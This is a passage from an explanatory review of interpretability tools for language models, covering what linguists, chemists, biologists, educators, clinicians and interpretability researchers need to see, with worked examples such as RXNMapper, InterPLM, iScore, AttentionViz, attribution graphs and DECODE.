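The 2025 filler-gap study says that experiments like its own can help people understand linguistic structure and language learning. Noam Chomsky disagrees, saying in a personal communication that Millière quotes that language models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything".

The disagreement depends largely on the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and performance, what the speaker actually says and understands. Performance includes slips of the tongue and the effects of limited memory. Language models learn from text, which is a record of performance. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if competence and performance are very different, we may learn little about competence from a model that imitates text. Even if researchers worked out how the model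 finds the subject of a verb, people might do it differently.

Millière replies that the argument depends heavily on the "if". Many linguists reject such a large gap, and for them models could be informative about competence too. One reason for assuming the gap was the belief that nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone. If a model without built-in grammatical rules does so, that reason becomes weaker. Dupre also accepts that models could provide indirect evidence, for instance about which kinds of grammar a learner could plausibly acquire.

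Comparisons between the behaviour of models and people are hard to interpret. Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL chose the right verb in short nested clauses but did worse than chance when the clauses were three words longer, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". They concluded that such models lack a core part of human linguistic ability. But the people had received training and feedback that the model had not. When Lampinen gave another model, Chinchilla, a few examples first, it did better than the people. The people themselves had performed near chance on their first few difficult sentences. A better language model also isn't necessarily a better model of people. The smallest version of GPT-2 predicts people's word reading times more accurately than the much larger GPT-3 does.

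How much linguists can learn about language from a result therefore depends on the claim they want to test. The attention head that Clark and colleagues found for direct objects shows that a learner can pick up this relation from unlabelled text, which is relevant to claims that it must be innate. It does not show that children learn the relation in the same way, especially as BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words or word pieces, far more than any child hears. Studies that limit the training data are better suited to questions about children, and *Filling in the Mechanisms* examines how models learn filler-gap constructions under such developmental constraints. Claims about how people process sentences also require evidence from people, such as reading times.

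Millière cites an analysis of publications which found that theoretical linguists almost completely ignore experiments on language models. The makers of the visualisation tools have done little to reach them. The two linguists who helped design LMFingerprints and the one who tested LayerFlow were computational linguists. Berger's three testers studied computer science, and Wang and colleagues had only planned a user study when they presented Dodrio.

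## What do experts in other fields need to see?

A chemist can tell whether a predicted reaction makes sense, and a teacher can tell whether a summary deserves its mark, but neither learns much from an attention weight in layer 11. A tool for such experts has to translate the model's parts into things the experts work with, such as atoms, amino acids, clinical findings or marking criteria. The translation can be wrong, so they also need something to check it against, and what is available for this differs a lot between fields.

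### From an attention head to an atom mapping

When acetic acid reacts with methanol, the main product is methyl acetate, in which one oxygen atom links the two halves of the molecule. That oxygen could have come from either starting molecule, and the product would look the same. An atom mapping identifies the source by matching every atom in the product to an atom in the starting molecules. Chemists use these mappings to classify reactions, derive general rules from examples and plan syntheses, but working them out by hand is slow.

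In *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*, Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021) trained a small transformer on 2.8 million patent reactions without any mappings between reactant and product atoms. The reactions were in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text (methanol is "CO"), and the model learned by filling in randomly hidden parts of that text. The team then examined the attention heads visually. Some heads scanned the text forwards or backwards, some concentrated on the symbols that open and close rings, and others connected atoms in the product to atoms in the reactants. For this kind of exploration, the paper points readers to BertViz and to exBERT, a similar viewer that two team members had helped build.

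A line between two letters in a SMILES string is still awkward to read, so the team wrote an algorithm, RXNMapper, that turns one such head into a complete mapping:

1. For each pair of a product atom and a reactant atom, it adds up the attention in both directions. Pairs of different elements get zero.
2. It matches the two atoms with the highest value.
3. It multiplies the values between their neighbours by 90, because atoms that are bonded before a reaction often stay bonded.
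4. It sets the other values for the matched atoms to zero and returns to step 2 until every product atom has a partner.

Suppose that the algorithm has just matched the carbon next to the linking oxygen in methyl acetate to the carbon in methanol. With invented numbers, the values for the linking oxygen change like this:

| Possible origin of the linking oxygen | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
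| Acetic acid, oxygen with a double bond | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Acetic acid, oxygen with a hydrogen | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Methanol | 0.25 | 22.5 |

Attention alone would have picked the acid, but the extra step picks methanol, which is correct for this type of reaction. The chemist can then look at an ordinary structural drawing in which each pair of matched atoms has the same number, and can spot a wrong number without knowing what an attention head is. RXNMapper also has an online demo.

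### How accurate is the mapping?

Schwaller and colleagues chose the head (layer 11, head 6) by its accuracy on about 1,000 patent reactions that a rule-based program had already mapped. On 49,000 further reactions, RXNMapper agreed with the program 96.8% of the time. The team went through the 1,551 disagreements by hand:

| Verdict | Reactions |
|---|---|
| RXNMapper's mapping was better than the reference | 436 |
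| The two mappings were equivalent | 415 |
| The recorded reaction was itself questionable | 369 |
| RXNMapper was wrong | 284 |
| The record lacked a key reagent | 47 |

After this review, the team put the accuracy at 99.4%. However, they reviewed only disagreements. Any mistake that RXNMapper shared with the reference program would still have counted as correct, so the review could hardly lower the score.

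The reference turned out to be a weak point. Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues (2026), in *RXNMapper-v2*, found about 100 unreliable reactions in this dataset in addition to errors that another team had already reported. Some had typing errors or wrong mappings, and others had several plausible mappings. They tested the original RXNMapper again on three other datasets, together with a retrained version and LocalMapper, a rival that learned with human guidance:

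| Test set | Original RXNMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | LocalMapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark (1,758 reactions) | 86.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Wide range of reaction types (13,862) | 85.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% |
| Medicinal chemistry at AstraZeneca (103,286) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 94.1% |

The scoring method also affects the reported accuracy. In a symmetrical molecule, different atom numberings can describe the same mapping, and ignoring this changed the original model's score on the second test set by 4.9 percentage points. A chemist who reads "99.4% accurate" therefore needs to know which reactions the test included and how the testers compared the answers.

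The models still do badly on rearrangements, in which the carbon skeleton reorganises, because they tend to match parts that look alike. Since these errors are predictable, a chemist can check rearrangements by hand and rely more on the tool for routine reactions.

For the new version, Grandjean and colleagues scored all the heads in the last three layers at 150 stages of training (3,600 candidates if each layer has eight heads, as before). They kept the candidate that mapped 4,533 known reactions most accurately, so they did not need to look for the best head in a viewer. The pictures helped to discover that such heads exist, but testing them against known answers is a better way to choose among them.

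Later users may never see attention. *CarAT* (2025), which traces carbon atoms through industrial production, converts a company's purchasing and production records into reactions, runs RXNMapper on them and uses the result to list where the atoms came from.

### Attention on a folded protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from a set of 20, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, but a biologist can't tell the shape just by reading the sequence. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) point out in *BERTology Meets Biology* that models of ordinary language automate something people can already do, while protein models deal with processes that people do not fully understand. Biologists therefore need experimental records to judge what a protein model has learned.

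Vig and colleagues compared attention heads with three kinds of record. Contacts are pairs of amino acids that lie within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. Binding sites are places where the protein attaches to other molecules. Modification sites are places where the cell alters the protein after making it. For each head, they counted only attention weights above 0.3 and calculated

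$$p = \frac{\text{strong attention weights that match the property}}{\text{all strong attention weights}}$$

If a head has 200 strong weights and 90 of them connect amino acids in contact, $p$ is 0.45. This only means something in comparison with how common the property is. These are the results for TapeBert, one of the five models tested:

| Property | Attention head (layer-head) | Share of strong attention | How common the property is |
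|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 12-4 | 45% | 1.3% of pairs |
| Binding site | 11-6 | 49% | 4.8% of positions |
| Modification site | 11-6 | 64% | 0.8% of positions |

In the largest model, the best head for contacts reached 63%. Vig and colleagues also compared the results with randomly shuffled attention weights and corrected for testing many heads. One head appears twice in the table, with shares that add up to more than 100%, so some positions evidently have both labels. Naming this head after either function would be misleading.

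One viewer draws a head's attention as orange lines on a three-dimensional model of the protein. Two amino acids 40 positions apart in the sequence may be neighbours once the protein folds. A biologist can see this at once on the model, whereas BertViz would only show a long line between them. In a protein from HIV, most of one head's attention went to position 27, where a class of HIV drugs binds. A biologist who studies that protein would recognise the site immediately.

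Vig and colleagues call their analysis purely associative. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, repeats this caution.

### Browsing the features of a protein model

Newer tools use sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on each of the six layers of ESM-2, a small protein model, and put the features in an online browser. The browser shows which proteins activate a feature, where it is active on the folded structure, which other features are similar, and whether it matches a label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database.

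To measure the matches, Simon and Zou had to adapt the usual F1 score to the way biologists label proteins. One feature is active at just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain. It was right on all 45 such proteins in the test set, so its precision was 1. But the label covers hundreds of amino acids, and the feature picks out only two of them, so its recall was 0.011:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

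Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain. A domain counts as detected if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises both recall and the F1 score in this example to 1. This measure is lenient, but it suits a user who wants to know whether a protein contains the domain rather than where the domain ends.

In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 score above 0.5 for at least one of 433 biological concepts, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. Each layer has 10,240 features but only 320 neurons, so the proportions are closer, at about 25% and 14%. The number of concepts matched is more informative, at up to 143 for features and only 15 for neurons. More features also have more chances to match something, but a control makes luck an unlikely explanation. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on it, no feature matched any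 of the 433 concepts, though many still matched individual types of amino acid, which are visible in the input.

Some apparent errors were useful. One feature was highly active on proteins with a short pattern called a Nudix box, and on one protein that had no such label in the Swiss-Prot database. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so Swiss-Prot had probably missed it. A different feature suggested unrecorded binding sites in a family of enzymes, but Simon and Zou say that confirming these needs further work.

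They also ran a small causal test. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features are active on this pattern. Increasing one of these features at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. The model therefore uses the feature to some extent, at least in this simple case.

Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions for a sample of 1,200 features, then used them to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72. Claude also had the database's information about those proteins, so the descriptions may explain only part of that result. A biologist should read them as cautiously as the automatic labels on Neuronpedia.

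The evidence for both protein viewers is about the models, and neither paper's main text reports testing its viewer with biologists.

### Why an independent standard helps

Biologists keep records of where particular parts of proteins and genomes occur, so people who did not build a tool can test it against those records. There is no similar record of every place where a feature labelled "documentation links" should be active.

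The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, reported a sparse autoencoder feature that detects prophages (viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome). *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on all its test genomes. In some, the feature was active in just the right regions, and in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal vectors scored 0.680. The feature therefore detects something real, but a few well-chosen pictures of it would not have shown a biologist that the classifier is the better tool for finding prophages.

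Reference standards can be incomplete as well as wrong. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025. A feature that matches no entry could be meaningless or could correspond to a motif that biologists have not yet described.

*PLM-eXplain* splits a protein model's vectors into one part made of known biological properties, which a biologist can read directly, and a compressed remainder. If a prediction depends mostly on the remainder, the biologist learns that the known properties do not explain it.

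### Marking students' summaries

In education, the natural units are marking criteria. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for learning engineers, the data scientists who develop teaching software. Their models mark students' summaries of textbook sections. Experts scored 4,690 summaries on six criteria, including main idea, cohesion and paraphrasing. The team condensed these into two scores, Content and Wording, and trained a separate model to predict each. On both scores, 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.

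Users can edit a summary in iScore and watch its scores change. The tool can also remove each sentence or token in turn, swap words for synonyms or correct the spelling, and then underline the text in colours that show how the score changed. If a summary scores 0.7 for Content but 0.2 without its second sentence, the underline on that sentence shows a difference of −0.5. A separate view shows attention weights. A 700-token input can have about 70 million weights, so users choose one token at a time and see its weights by layer, by head and as coloured underlining in the text.

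Three learning engineers used iScore for a month. All were graduate students who had helped to design it and knew a good deal about language processing, so they don't represent teachers well. One of them noticed in the attention view that most tokens drew only on nearby text. The model, a Longformer, handles long inputs by limiting most attention to a sliding window, and only one special token could exchange information with the entire text. He could have found this limit in the model's settings, but the attention view gave him a reason to look. He then let every token in the summary exchange information with the entire text and retrained the model, which explained 82% of the variation in Content scores, up from 79%.

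Another engineer found that removing the first sentence lowered the score by nearly 90% in some models. The engineer suspected a technical cause, because the special token sits at the start of the input, though a good opening sentence does matter in a summary. The drop was smaller in the retrained models.

All three considered the automatic edits the most useful feature for building trust. One engineer had trouble telling which attention weights stood out from the noise, and another said the attention view did not make the model fully transparent. The attention view did help the engineer who could change the model. Anyone who knows what a good summary looks like can benefit from the edits, so a teacher would probably want only those.

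In iScore, the experts' marks provide a standard for judging the scores but not the reasons behind them. Nobody had recorded how much each sentence should contribute, so the engineers had to judge for themselves whether a drop of 90% was a fault.

### Do clinicians need to see inside the model?

Much of the research with clinicians concerns systems that predict a risk from patient data, not language models. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, doctors and nurses did not want an explanation for everything. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who might have another lung disease. Two participants thought experience matters, and one of them, also a nurse, said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff.

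Seven participants wanted explanations that fit their own mental model, and four valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view. Those seven may trust an explanation because it matches their beliefs, a risk that Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe for linguists.

*From principles to practice*, a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, argues that for systems that generate text, traceable sources are often more useful than scores for each part of the input. The system should link its statements to dated records or documents where it can, and separate what it retrieved from what it wrote. If it writes that a patient's kidney function has declined, a link to the last two blood tests lets the doctor check this in seconds, which no attention map could do. Links should also help lawyers, who can open a cited judgment and see whether it supports the argument.

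Clinicians may also want to know how confident a system is, but a confidence score can mislead them. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends reporting the certainty of an explanation and notes that this increases clinicians' trust. Yet *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* cites evidence that language models often show high confidence when they are wrong. A confidence score is only helpful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked "90% confident" are correct.

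Similar past cases can also support a prediction without showing the model's internals, provided that the field can define what counts as similar. This is possible in chemistry. Schwaller and colleagues point out that an atom mapping links a predicted reaction to training reactions that follow the same template, so a chemist can look up the precedents. Similarity between patients is harder to define.

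Some researchers want to bring methods that examine a model's internals into medicine. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* proposes sparse features for medical language models. These features could help people who build or audit such systems, but the case for showing them to doctors at work is weak so far. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review, warns that a model's written reasons can be fluent but unfaithful, and identifies the lack of tests with clinicians as a gap.

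Such tests will be harder to design than those for RXNMapper. The CLIX-M checklist recommends comparing explanations with a known correct answer where one exists. For a scan, that answer can be the region a specialist has outlined. For a written recommendation about insulin, two competent doctors may reach the same decision for different reasons, so agreement with one doctor's reasons would not show that an explanation is correct.

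## What do researchers who study a model's internal workings need to see?

Interpretability researchers want to know how a model arrives at an answer, even when the answer is correct and nobody plans to change the model. Unlike biologists working with a protein model, they have no independent records to check an explanation against. They therefore use visualisations mainly to form hypotheses, and need a way to test those hypotheses afterwards.

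The five researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed for AttentionViz had three goals:

1. Understand what attention contributes to a model's behaviour. All five wanted this, and one hoped it would help explain why language models fail at reasoning and mathematics.
2. Compare attention heads. Three of them thought that if two heads behave alike, it might be possible to remove one.
3. Find anomalies. Four wanted to spot irregular behaviour, for example a model that attends to the wrong words but still gives the right answer.

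These goals concern how a head behaves in general, while BertViz, Attention Flows and Dodrio show one input at a time. A researcher who notices a pattern in one sentence has to check many more to find out whether it recurs.

### Queries and keys in one plot

AttentionViz shows many sentences at once. For each head, it computes the query and the key of every token in 200 sentences, which gives about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers. It then projects them all into one scatterplot, with queries in green and keys in pink. A query near a key should mean a high attention weight, for the following reason:

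$$\|q - k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k$$

If all the query and key vectors had the same length, a smaller distance between a query and a key would always mean a larger product $q \cdot k$, and so a higher attention weight. But their lengths vary, and the queries often cluster away from the keys. Two adjustments make distance reflect attention weights more closely without changing the weights.

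The first adds the same vector $v$ to every key in a head, so that the centre of the keys coincides with the centre of the queries. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which does not affect the argument, the new weight for key $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{q \cdot (k_j + v)}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot (k_m + v)}} = \frac{e^{q \cdot v}\, e^{q \cdot k_j}}{e^{q \cdot v} \sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}} = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}$$

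The factor $e^{q \cdot v}$ appears in every term, so it cancels. For example, a query (2, 1) has dot products of 2 and 1 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding (1, 3) to both keys raises the dot products to 7 and 6, but their difference is still 1, so the weights don't change.

The second adjustment multiplies every query by a number $c$ and divides every key by it, which leaves each query-key product unchanged. Without this step, the queries in some GPT-2 heads would form a tight cluster surrounded by widely scattered keys. The software sets $c$ so that distances match products as closely as possible, giving nearby pairs more weight.

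After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. Distance is therefore a good substitute for attention in BERT and a rougher one in GPT-2, before the projection adds its own errors. Attention also works only within one input, so closeness between points from different inputs does not indicate attention between them.

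The opening screen shows all 144 heads in a grid of small scatterplots, and Yeh and colleagues learned to recognise some of the shapes. Several heads in BERT's layer 3 form spirals. When they coloured one spiral by position, words early in a sentence were on the outside and later words were further in. A BertViz-style view of single sentences confirmed that each token attended mostly to the next one. In heads where queries and keys overlap, tokens attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word.

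The grid also showed that queries in GPT-2 were on average 4.59 units shorter than keys, while in BERT the difference was only 0.41. None of the experts could explain this anomaly. A later paper on very large vision transformers identified uncontrolled query and key lengths as a cause of unstable training, so the observation may have been a useful lead.

Two of the original five researchers and two new ones then saw a demonstration. They particularly valued the grid, and one remarked that small plots are easy to program oneself but large collections are not. Another distrusted the spirals because t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Two suggested adding causal tracing, to follow attention through the model and test hypotheses. AttentionViz meets the second goal well but the first only in part, since it leaves out the value vectors and so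 doesn't show what information a head moves.

### From attention to the flow of information

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention visualisations were popular around 2019, and researchers almost immediately began to dispute whether attention explains a model's predictions. By mid-2024, researchers could extract sparse features from models with billions of parameters. Newer visualisation tools trace a single prediction back through the whole model.

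*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph. Each node is a token's hidden state at some depth, and each edge is an attention or feed-forward step. The tool works backwards from the prediction and keeps only the edges whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Many heads and neurons perform their particular function on only a few inputs, so it makes sense to inspect them only when they contribute to the prediction.

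Clicking on an attention edge shows which heads were responsible for it. The tool draws a contribution map next to the usual attention map, showing how much each token added through a given head. Clicking on a hidden state shows its logit-lens reading and the words that the last step promoted or suppressed. In one example, the small model OPT-125m has to complete the end date of a war that began in 1732, and a feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

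Tufanov and colleagues report that the underlying method is about 100 times faster than typical activation-patching methods because it doesn't need a separate run for every component. But the method only estimates importance, so a researcher who finds an interesting path still has to intervene on it.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, put a simple intervention into the picture itself. Their main display is a logit-lens grid with a modified decoder. Models such as Mistral and Llama use one matrix to turn words into vectors and another to turn vectors back into words. Early hidden states are easier to read with the first and late ones with the second, so the tool mixes the two according to depth:

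$$W_\ell = \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) W_{in}^{\top} + \frac{\ell}{L}\, W_{out}$$

At layer 8 of 32, the decoder is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix. A second display is a Sankey diagram whose band widths show how much each attention and feed-forward step contributes to the prediction.

In an example from Brunello and colleagues, Mistral 7B had to reverse the digits of 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. They looked through the grid for the missing 8 and found it in the output of one feed-forward network, four layers from the end. That network accounted for 1.7% of the flow, against at least 1.8% for the others in its layer. They suspected that the model had found the right digit but failed to pass it on. To check, they replaced the 3 in the hidden state with an 8. The model then wrote 432348313, the correct answer with an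 extra 3 at the end.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because inserting an 8 shortly before the output would push almost any model towards printing an 8, whatever caused the original mistake. A difference between 1.7% and 1.8% could also easily be chance. A better test would strengthen the feed-forward network's own output and check whether the 8 survives, ideally on many numbers.

### How to build an attribution graph

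Neither tool says much about what a hidden state contains beyond the words it resembles. Feature pages on Neuronpedia do, but each describes one feature on its own. Attribution graphs join features together to show which ones led to others on a given prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic, and it has four steps:

1. Train a stand-in for the feed-forward networks. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward networks will output instead of rebuilding the vector it reads. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
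2. Put the stand-in into the model. With 10 million features, the altered version of a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
3. Correct it for one prompt. The software adds the missing part of each output back as an error term and fixes the attention weights at their original values. The corrected version reproduces the original output on this prompt exactly.
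4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens.

An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose three features feed into a fourth, with activities of 3, 2 and 1 and connections of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The edges are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, and the total is 2.0. If this exceeds the fourth feature's threshold, that feature becomes active, and the graph shows exactly where its activity came from.

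Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software therefore removes the nodes with little influence on the output. It converts the incoming edges of each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring minus signs, and puts them into a matrix $A$. The total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

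For example, if an output gets 40% of its input directly from feature X and 60% from feature Y, and Y gets half of its input from X, then X's influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt to four different sizes. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
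|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A researcher can read 27 nodes in a few minutes, but they leave out much more of the computation than 236 nodes would.

### Reading the graph for an invented acronym

One published graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

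The researcher starts from the output and follows the strongest edges back, opening the feature pages on the way. Three features are active on "Digital", each for a different spelling or context of the word. All three lead to the letter D, which is all that matters for this prompt, so the researcher merges them into a supernode, a group of features that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping, but no method they tested covered all the cases they needed.

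The simplified graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word leads to features for saying its first letter in the right position. These features lead to others for saying "DA" and "DAG", and then to the output. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym that already starts with N.

To test this reading, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one supernode at a time in the original model, with attention still fixed. Reversing a word's features weakened the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph. More generally, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, but the predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

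### What the graph leaves out

The word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, and the method can't show this because it fixes the attention weights in advance.

The omitted part is sometimes the most interesting. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered B because B was marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Older research on attention heads had already explained cases like "Aunt Sally", so the newer graph explains less about them than that research did.

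Three other gaps affect what a researcher can conclude:

- Error terms have no incoming edges, so every path that reaches one ends there. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and nobody could trace why the model refused.
- The graph shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names switch off, and a feature that is off doesn't appear unless the researcher thinks of adding it.
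- Features can be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now draw graphs with attention features, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. These features appear as triangles among the usual circles, and a panel lists the pairs of features that made the model attend from one position to another. This information was missing from the original "Aunt Sally" graph. So far, Neuronpedia can draw these graphs for only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

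### Which models can researchers inspect?

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced Circuit Tracer, a free library for computing attribution graphs, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, so the method no longer depends on one company's results.

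The table lists the language models each tool covers, with sizes in billions (B) or millions (M) of parameters. The Circuit Tracer entry comes from the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which another developer maintains as a copy of the project, so the official version may differ. The last entry is a selection from Neuronpedia's list.

| Tool | Language models |
|---|---|
| AttentionViz (2023) | BERT, GPT-2 |
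| LM Transparency Tool (2024) | GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2, and others that users add; tested up to 30B |
| InTraVisTo (2025) | Mistral 7B in the published examples |
| Circuit Tracer | Gemma 2 (2B), Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B), GPT-OSS (20B), Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) |
| Neuronpedia feature pages (May 2026) | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and many older models |

Feature pages cover newer and larger models than attribution graphs do. A graph needs transcoders for the whole model, while a set of feature pages can start from an autoencoder on a single layer. All the models in the table have public weights. Anthropic can draw graphs of Claude, but outside researchers can only study the graphs it publishes.

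### Who checks the labels?

A researcher who reads a graph relies on the labels of its features, but an ordinary autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Earlier studies typically checked around a hundred of them manually. Language models write and grade most labels, so the model that grades a label can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it, and no one notices.

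People mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds two-digit numbers, where they could run all 10,000 possible sums and see exactly when a feature was active. This showed that a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5", after reading only ordinary text passages, was actually for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as subtly different kinds of refusal.

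DECODE, the tool by Kim and colleagues, helps interpretability researchers find out which labels are wrong and why. It collects three explanations of each feature, written by models from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and three scores for each explanation. It also measures how far the explanations agree. The software splits them into phrases, groups similar phrases into clusters, and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{3} \sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\, W_k$$

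$E_k$ is the number of models with a phrase in cluster $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that cluster. Each model has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. Suppose three models write two phrases each, so each phrase weighs 0.5. All three models mention mathematics, two mention textbooks, and one mentions France. The clusters contribute 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so $S$ is 2/3. A high score makes a label more credible, although models can also agree because they share a bias.

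The researcher works through three stages. The first compares pairs of similar features, to see whether they divide a concept sensibly. The second asks whether the explanations fit the text passages that activate a feature. The third takes the features with poor explanations and looks for the cause. Each feature ends up in one of five categories:

| Category | What the researcher finds | Where the fault lies |
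|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line | Autoencoder |
| Well explained | The explanations match the passages | No fault |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | Explaining models |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | Explaining models |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing in common | Autoencoder |

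The last column shows the researcher what to repair. If the autoencoder has learned a meaningless feature, better prompts for the explaining models can't help, and the researcher would have to retrain the autoencoder.

The researcher labels a few dozen features per stage, and a classifier extends these labels to the rest. DECODE first suggests typical features to label, then those the classifier labels with the least confidence, and finally those that two other classifiers label differently from the first.

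### Three experts and 16,384 features

Three interpretability researchers each used DECODE for about two hours on an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand. After the classifier had extended these labels, the totals were as follows:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
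| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three found that roughly half of the features had good explanations and that most of the others were noisy. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder and not from the models that explain it.

To check the labels, one member of the team and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours labelling 233 of the features again. Kim and colleagues compared the results using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

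| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert's whole session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Only the labels that expert assigned by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the labels the classifier added | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' judgments were much better than the automatic scores, but most of the advantage disappeared when the classifier extended them. The 233 features include many that DECODE had selected because they were difficult, so the classifier may do better on other features. Even so, nearly all the labels in the table of totals come from the classifier. The high count of noisy features is fairly plausible, since each expert's session recovered 67% to 87% of the noisy features in the reference set, while the automatic scores recovered 10%. The counts for missed syntax and missed context are much less reliable,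 as the range from 70 to 1,187 suggests.

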